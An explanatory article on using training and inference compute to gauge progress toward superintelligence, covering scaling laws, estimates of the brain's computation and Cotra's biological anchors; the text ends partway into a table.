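# Compute as an Indicator of Approaching Superintelligence

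## What is compute, and why watch it for signs of superintelligence?

Compute is the computation used to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the hardware that supplies that computation. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Nobody can directly measure how far off superintelligence is, so some researchers propose estimating how much compute it would need and comparing that with the compute AI developers have. This approach is appealing partly because compute, unlike ability, can be expressed as a single number.

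### Units and definitions

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, while a chip, a data centre or, by analogy, a brain has a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introductory series on the subject, likens the total to a distance, since how long the trip takes depends on the vehicle. The two measures are easy to confuse because many authors write FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the speed.

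Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. During training, a language model receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Inference means running the finished model, including any extra time it spends reasoning before it answers.

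Loss scores the predictions. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over text that the developer held back from training, and lower is better. Small differences in loss matter a lot. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on the company's main test set and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. The post links this further drop to new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, but also states that nobody could be sure beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values.

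The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. Its rough example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would have to outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as only having to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet Bostrom's definition well before it met DeepMind's, and possibly with far less compute, so any claim about "the compute for superintelligence"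 depends on which definition is used.

### One training run, counted two ways

Microsoft has published enough about a recent training run to show how its compute can be calculated. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose base, MAI-Base-1, has 962 billion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion of them on any one token. In its mixture-of-experts layers, each token passes through 8 of 512 specialised blocks. The main training phase covered 30 trillion tokens, and later "mid-training" phases covered another 3.55 trillion.

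The standard estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits it to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the DeepMind team behind a model called Chinchilla. The 6 comes from counting. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out the adjustments on the way back costs about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model N is the active count, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, sets out. So:

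6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who plugged in all 962 billion parameters by mistake would get 1.9 × 10²⁶, about 28 times too much.

The same total can come from the hardware side, as chips × speed × utilisation × time. Microsoft trained on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Take 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the peak speed of one chip. No cluster sustains its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other: *Hugging Carbon* cites a measurement of mixture-of-experts training in which communication took up 32% of the time and utilisation fell from 32.5% to 27.9%. At 30%, the cluster delivers

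8,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.30 = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

and reaches 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP after roughly 1.2 million seconds, or thirteen and a half days. (The speed and the utilisation are round assumptions, so the thirteen days are an illustration and not a record of what Microsoft did.) An outsider who could see the cluster, but who believed it had spent a month on this one model, would arrive at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than double the right answer.

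The 7.0 × 10²⁴ figure leaves out some of the compute used to develop the model. By convention, a training-compute figure covers only the final run, not the trial runs before it. This figure also covers only pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Microsoft then trained the model for thousands of further steps by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and D includes none of that. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year such later stages have started to match and overtake pre-training in the amount of compute they use. An observer can include these stages by counting hardware, if they know what the chips were used for, but not by counting pre-training tokens.

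Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 7 × 10¹⁰ for this model. The compute used to train the model could therefore generate roughly 100 trillion tokens of output. With enough users, or long enough chains of reasoning, running the model uses more total compute than training it did.

### Where known models stand

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, publishes estimates for other models. All rows here except the first are Epoch's.

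| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft) | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | Active parameters and tokens, as above |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time; low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Inferred from benchmark scores; low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens; high precision |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and company statements |
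| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Company statements, often vague; very uncertain |

Epoch AI estimated the compute in the Claude row from benchmark scores, as it does when a company discloses too little. In its checks on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to place a model on the scale, but the estimate can't be used to test whether ability follows compute, because it is already based on benchmark scores, which measure ability.

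Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest publicly known training run. There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that trend gives around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a run one year after Grok 4, but newer models do not always use more compute. Epoch judges that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was short of time and focused on the later training stages of a smaller model.

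### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data, and so from its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss of language models falls as a power of each of these. The form most people now quote comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) identifies E with the entropy of natural text, which is the uncertainty about the next word that remains even when all the preceding text is known. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the finite amount of data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast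 they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by fitting the formula to the losses of many trained models.

Suppose, for round numbers, that α and β are both 0.3. Ten times the parameters then halves the model penalty, since 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, and ten times the data halves the data penalty. Compute is proportional to N times D, so halving both penalties takes a hundred times the compute. Halving them again takes ten thousand times the original compute, and E stays the same throughout.

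For any fixed compute budget C, there is a best split between model size N and data D. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)), so if α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. Substituting these values into the formula gives a loss that depends only on compute, and in the example the part of the loss above E shrinks as C^−0.15. Microsoft AI fit a curve of this kind to a "ladder" of smaller models and use it to check whether a design change still helps as models grow.

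Two training runs with equal compute can end at different losses, depending on how developers split the compute between model size and training data. Research on the best split has changed. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, without dramatically more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that tokens should grow in proportion to parameters, which meant developers could reach a lower loss with the same chips. Developers also depart from the optimum on purpose. Microsoft puts it near 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter for its designs, but trained MAI-Base-1 on more than 800 because a compact model is cheaper to run.

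*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that the formula is easy to interpret but often fits significantly worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support. Nobody knows the value of E, the floor on loss, for real text. Mint's *Explained* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that near the floor, progress in loss will appear to slow, while smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening loss curve is weak evidence that AI progress is slowing.

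### The case for starting from compute

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) argues that compute is the most important driver of AI progress. It first points out that almost all the most impressive AI systems of the previous decade, including AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, used amounts of compute that would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980, and that simple methods have repeatedly started to work only once computing became cheap enough.

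The article then considers two rival explanations, data and algorithms. Data should be less of a constraint than compute, because when a compute budget is split optimally between model size and data, the data needed grows only as the square root of the budget, so a hundredfold larger budget needs ten times the text. Algorithms are harder to rule out, because better methods reduce the compute that a given result requires, and in areas such as chess engines they have contributed about as much as hardware has. Epoch AI thinks this coincidence needs explaining. If good ideas came purely from theory, there would be no particular reason for the two rates to match. They would match if many ideas only work at scale, or if finding them takes many experiments, and in either case progress in algorithms would ultimately depend on hardware too. Epoch calls this explanation speculative and adopts it only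 tentatively, which seems about right.

The data argument now looks weaker. In 2023 Epoch AI expected low-quality internet text to sustain the trend until at least 2030. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and they are unsure whether data from simulations and from the models themselves can fill the gap. They agree that scaling has been the main driver so far. But they also say that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually all realistic domains, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. This is a reason not to infer intelligence directly from a FLOP count.

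Compute is also easier to forecast than ability. Genewein and colleagues split the question of how capable machines will be, and when, into how much compute will exist and what that compute will be able to do. They call the second question hard, but trends in the amount of compute have been fairly steady for at least a decade. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, and investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5. Together these give roughly the fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs. Better algorithms contribute a further factor of about three.

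The product of all three factors is the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute times the gains from better algorithms since some reference year. (A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods nine times as efficient as the reference year's counts as 9 × 10²⁶.) DeepMind's team round the product, 11.25, down to ten and warn that the errors compound as well. Still, the disagreements about physical compute are small by the standards of the field. DeepMind's figure for the largest runs is fourfold growth a year, and Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models is fivefold. After three years, the resulting totals differ by only about a factor of two.

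Finally, people can count compute before a model exists, while they can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. A developer has to obtain chips and power before training starts, and can calculate the size of a planned run in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases its argument for early intervention on this, and adds that tests for dangerous abilities cannot address failure modes nobody has thought of. Outsiders can do some of the counting too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers use. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report Epoch's estimate that there are about 20 million AI chips worldwide, a number Epoch expects to double roughly every nine months.

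### Necessary, perhaps not sufficient

None of this shows that enough compute produces superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence" (September 2026). If he is right, a developer could meet every compute requirement derived from language models and produce a better language model but not superintelligence.

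Genewein and colleagues are much more optimistic about scaling, but even they describe a relatively broad consensus that today's approach will not reach human-level AGI without changes. It lacks, for example, the ability to keep learning after training and to make robust decisions in interactive settings. They consider such additions evolutions of the current approach. The crux is probably whether researchers will add the missing pieces in the normal course of scaling up. If so, compute remains a fair guide to progress. If the pieces require a fresh start, compute totals will make superintelligence seem too close before the discovery and possibly too distant after it, since nobody knows how much compute the new method would take.

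A necessary condition is still useful to know because it can rule things out. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI hardware in the world could deliver at most about 10²² FLOP/s. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (one estimate among several), that hardware could have run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers, even if perfect human-level software had appeared overnight. The human labour force is about 3 billion. This limit applies to any algorithm that is no more efficient than the brain, but it rises as hardware is added. For example, 20 million chips at the same generous speed per chip would support about 80 million human-equivalent workers.

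A disappointing result would also be informative. *Transformative AI and Compute* concludes that if developers pass the plausible compute requirements and nothing transformative happens, the missing pieces are very likely algorithmic.

### Forecast, alarm and filter

People want compute figures for different jobs, and an estimate that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

Epoch AI's model turns a compute requirement into a forecast date for "transformative" AI, roughly AI that makes the world economy grow by 30% in a year. Its inputs are the training compute such a system needs and the growth rates of spending, hardware performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. The weakest input is the compute requirement, which the model centres near 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A thousandfold error in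 the requirement moves the date by only three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but by about ten years if it doubles each year.

An alarm goes off at a fixed amount of compute and triggers a response, such as a pause in development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, subtitled "Building the Pause Button", concerns this kind of alarm. A thousandfold error in the threshold would make the alarm useless. If the threshold is too high, the alarm goes off after superintelligence has arrived. If it is too low, the alarm goes off for ordinary commercial models until people learn to ignore it.

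A filter selects models for closer study, and conclusions about them come from that study. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using training compute only in roughly this way. It calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", less directly related to risk than ability is, and advises against using it to decide high-stakes questions directly. It interprets the legal thresholds in the EU and the former US executive order as mainly filters. A filter can include harmless models as long as reviewers can keep up with the number selected. Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, and extrapolates to around 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

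### Five tests of an indicator

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators use training compute, partly because it is easy to measure, related to ability and difficult to circumvent. A sign of approaching superintelligence should probably be early, measurable, tied to ability, stable over time and hard to evade.

An early indicator moves while there is still time to act on it. Chip orders do well on this test, while the compute that users spend on a finished model does poorly, because the model is already out by then. An indicator is measurable if two competent people with the same records would arrive at the same number, as they would for MAI-Base-1 but not for a model whose maker publishes nothing. An indicator is tied to ability if it rises when ability rises, ideally at a known rate. Falling loss alone does not establish this connection.

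The most obvious problem with raw FLOP counts is stability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after four years will achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Heim and Koessler consider compute durable compared with ability benchmarks, which can go out of date quickly, but they accept that algorithmic efficiency is a challenge for any fixed number. Effective compute solves this problem in theory but is harder to measure, because outsiders can only estimate indirectly how much a private laboratory's methods have improved.

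Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can't evade a compute threshold by simply using less compute and keeping the same ability. That is true for a given architecture and training algorithm. But a developer can train an equally able model below the threshold by using a better algorithm, or by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer when it runs.

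## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Researchers estimating how much compute human-level AI would need started with the human brain because it is the only known system with human-level ability. If a brain performs a certain number of operations per second, a computer that performs as many should be fast enough, given the right software. Estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²⁵ operations per second, largely because they answer different questions. All of them cover only the speed needed to run an existing system and exclude the compute needed to create it.

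The history of AI gave early researchers another reason to count operations. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) had been enough for computers to track a white line, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Bostrom made a similar comparison with animals in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Computers of the 1970s had roughly the computing power of an insect and, in his view, roughly its intelligence. He thought AI had stagnated because the hardware was too weak, and he expected that to change soon.

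### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. He found one in the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and roboticists had written programs that did something similar. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

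10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at about one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two figures consistent. This is a weak check, because Moravec had no independent measure of that efficiency.

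Moravec's estimate depends heavily on how he scales from the retina to the whole brain. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count instead of size multiplies the retina's computation by 1,000, which gives only 10¹² instructions per second for the whole brain.

The retina step might instead make Moravec's estimate too low. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in its *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.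 Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence because nobody has shown that the task requires networks that large.

Moravec's total comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumed that very efficient programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell.

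### Bostrom's range

Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound. For an upper bound he counted the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. The calculation treats one bit as one operation and assumes the computer has to simulate every neuron individually. Bostrom thought the true requirement might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together and much of that activity is probably redundant. But he noted that if engineers can only learn to write Moravec's efficient programs by first building a whole artificial brain, those programs won't reduce the computation needed for that first brain.

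The rate of 100 signals per second now looks far too high. Carlsmith considers 0.1 to 1 per second most plausible. At those rates, Bostrom's formula gives between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵, so most of the gap between his two bounds disappears.

Bostrom then assumed that computing power would double every 12 to 18 months, and expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005, and Japan's Fugaku had reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020. He also made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough of the brain's basic principles for engineers to copy them in software, which was too optimistic.

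He added four postscripts to the paper. In 2000 he wrote that the measure to track was how much computing power a fixed sum such as $100 million could buy, since individual processors might stop getting faster while machines used more of them. In 2005 he noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, that an estimate based on hearing was also near 10¹⁴, and that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

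The 2005 postscript also gave a much higher estimate of about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for simulating a whole brain in fine detail. Blue Brain, a Swiss project, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons at that level of detail on a computer running at 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. (Scaling that up to the 10¹¹ neurons in Bostrom's original paper gives ten times his estimate.) Bostrom regarded his estimate as a potential upper bound if the project succeeded. In 2008 he clarified that he had only outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50%.

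### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is much more thorough. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked what computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can.

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. A model has to reproduce the signals each cell sends to others, but it can ignore anything inside the cell that doesn't affect those signals. The calculation in Open Philanthropy's summary starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 electrical pulses, or spikes, per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP for the effect of each spike, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷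 FLOP/s. Modelling when each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range.

Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within this range too, and that other kinds of signalling add little because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise. This could be an underestimate, because one neural-network model of a single neuron needs so much computation that it could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. On balance, though, he finds the reasons for a lower figure, such as noise and redundancy among neurons, more convincing.

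The functional method, which Moravec used, takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up from the compute that job needs. Besides the retina, Carlsmith tries the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then has to guess what share of the visual cortex does this kind of work and how much more compute the classifier would need to be as good as a person, and he calls these guesses "very made-up". His high-end guesses give 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

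The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP/s. This isn't a strict ceiling for the brain, because its computation may not resemble FLOP, and in theory a machine can do complicated computations while erasing very little. Several of the experts were nevertheless confident that the true requirement is far lower.

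The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, treats each spike crossing a synapse as a step between two points in a network, and supercomputer benchmarks also measure such steps. If brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as the computers in the comparison, a brain performs 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Nobody has checked whether brains have that ratio, and Carlsmith did not vet the method.

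Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts he reached probably leaned towards lower numbers. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

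### How biological detail raises the requirement

Whole brain emulation means running a model that reproduces the brain's behaviour and, at some chosen level of detail, its internal workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows which details matter. It repeats a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom.

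The simplest common model of a spiking neuron adds up incoming current, lets some of it leak away, and fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's 86 billion neurons, not counting synapses. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane, can take over a thousand FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Dividing each neuron into several compartments multiplies the computation further.

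The table shows that a brain model needs more computation as it includes more biological detail. The first three figures are Sandberg and Bostrom's, as listed by Katja Grace of AI Impacts in a post on the price of brain-scale hardware (Grace, 2015). The last two come from Open Philanthropy's summary.

| What the model reproduces | FLOP/s for a human brain |
| --- | --- |
| Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
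| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² |
| Chemistry of metabolism as well | 10²⁵ |
| Molecules, in real time (Henry Markram's estimate) | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Even the estimate in the first row is ten times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, although both describe networks of spiking neurons. Part of the reason is probably that many simulations update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened there. With 10¹⁴ synapses, even one FLOP per update adds up to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second, needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such event-driven methods to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, but by less in dense networks where many neurons fire at once.

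Researchers have run simplified brain models at human scale. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. An earlier simulation of the cerebellum alone ran 578 times slower than real time on a Japanese supercomputer capable of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for everything a brain does. Simulations this large tend to lose time fetching data from memory and passing it between chips, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

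*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of high-quality experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. More computing speed would not remove that barrier. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and a laptop can easily run a model of its nervous system. Yet the behaviour of digital worms is still limited and often inaccurate (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*).

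### Copying a brain or matching its work

A faithful copy of a particular brain may need one of the larger numbers in the table, but a machine that only has to do the same work may need far less computation, because it can do the work in a different way. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You could work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the steel's job, but you still wouldn't know the smallest number that would do, and the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer.

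Schons writes that language models have surpassed people at many cognitive tasks, although their internal structure has very little in common with brain tissue. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 uses about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. At 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone speaks, it runs at 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵. That figure may be too high, or the abilities these models lack may be the ones that need the most computation, but this comparison doesn't show which.

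A computer that reaches the speed estimated in either group would not necessarily be intelligent. For example, a machine that only multiplies random numbers at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s meets Carlsmith's requirement.

### Present hardware against the estimates

A current Nvidia processor of the kind Microsoft used has a peak speed of roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is 25 times Moravec's figure, if one instruction counts as one FLOP, and more than twice Carlsmith's central estimate. Forty of them reach Bostrom's upper bound. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 older Nvidia chips, above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This would cover a network of spiking neurons but is only a hundredth of what the table gives for modelling the electrical behaviour within each neuron. (These are peak speeds for low-precision arithmetic, which may not suit every brain model.)

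Computer memory has grown more slowly than speed. Moravec estimated that a brain needs one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes, and expected memory and speed to keep growing together, as they always had. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and the American supercomputer El Capitan in 2024, speed rose about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold. An Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU holds 288 gigabytes, about 1/350 of what Moravec thought a brain needs. A single chip can therefore be fast enough by his estimate but have far too little memory.

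Cost matters too, because a computer as fast as the brain has little effect if nobody can afford to run AI on it. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as matching the brain's computation at no greater cost than a brain. Its last update, in 2020, gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. The answer was so uncertain because the cost depends on how much computation the brain performs. At Grace's 2015 prices, renting enough hardware to match one brain cost about $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate and about $1 trillion an hour on the metabolic one.

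### Why fast hardware was not enough

Grace pointed out that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should have started by 2015. It had not, so either the brain performs more computation than Moravec estimated, or hardware alone doesn't determine when human-level AI arrives.

The fact that supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ in 2005 is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone was using them to build AI. Moravec had predicted this, since he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do one person's job. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he thought would happen in the 2020s. According to Dettmers (2015), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted brain-like computing power for 2020 and strong AI for 2030, because people can develop the software only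 after fast computers exist. Such a delay fits the evidence so far, but a theory that allows a delay of any length is hard to refute.

Carlsmith's more specific explanation is that creating an AI system takes far more compute than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. Counting arithmetic alone, Blue Gene/L could have run MAI-Base-1 in 2005 at about 3,700 tokens per second, but pre-training the model on the same machine would have taken about 850 years.

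## How much compute would it take to train human-level AI?

Estimates of the compute needed to train human-level AI come mainly from two methods. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses biological quantities such as the size of the brain and the length of evolution. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a scaling law to estimate how much compute would lower a model's loss until a reader can no longer tell its writing from a person's. Cotra gave most weight to an estimate of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, centres its estimate near 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Each estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

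Strictly speaking, both methods are about transformative AI (TAI), which Epoch AI defines as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Cotra's report. His *Forecasting transformative AI* describes TAI more specifically, as systems that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. This is slightly less demanding than human-level AI, since a system could automate research and still be bad at other things people do.

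### How Cotra calculates training compute

Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the amount of experience a person would take in in one second. At human reading speed, the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 come to about 100 billion subjective seconds. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience the model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. The last term is the number of such pieces it needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra took K and α from research on how much data existing models require. Her α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many pieces of feedback.

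Cotra sets F at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expects human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. She derives P from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thinks 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough, judging by how fast people read, speak and react. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain and about 300 times the size of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1.

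H is the hardest quantity to estimate. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, so its horizon is about a second, while a model that learns to run a company might get none for years. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and noted that disagreement about H explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she spoke to.

Most work mixes skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes all the time but strategy only over a whole game. If skills learned over short horizons carry over to long ones, training takes relatively little compute. Cotra illustrates this with a model in which a fraction q of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with the next longer horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. With q = 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. With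 q = 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

She handles this uncertainty by splitting the neural-network estimate into short, medium and long horizons. The median short horizon is 32 seconds and the median estimate is 10³¹ FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10¹³ pieces of feedback:

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32 seconds × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

### The six anchors

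Three more anchors come directly from biology. The table lists all six, with Cotra's probability that each one describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
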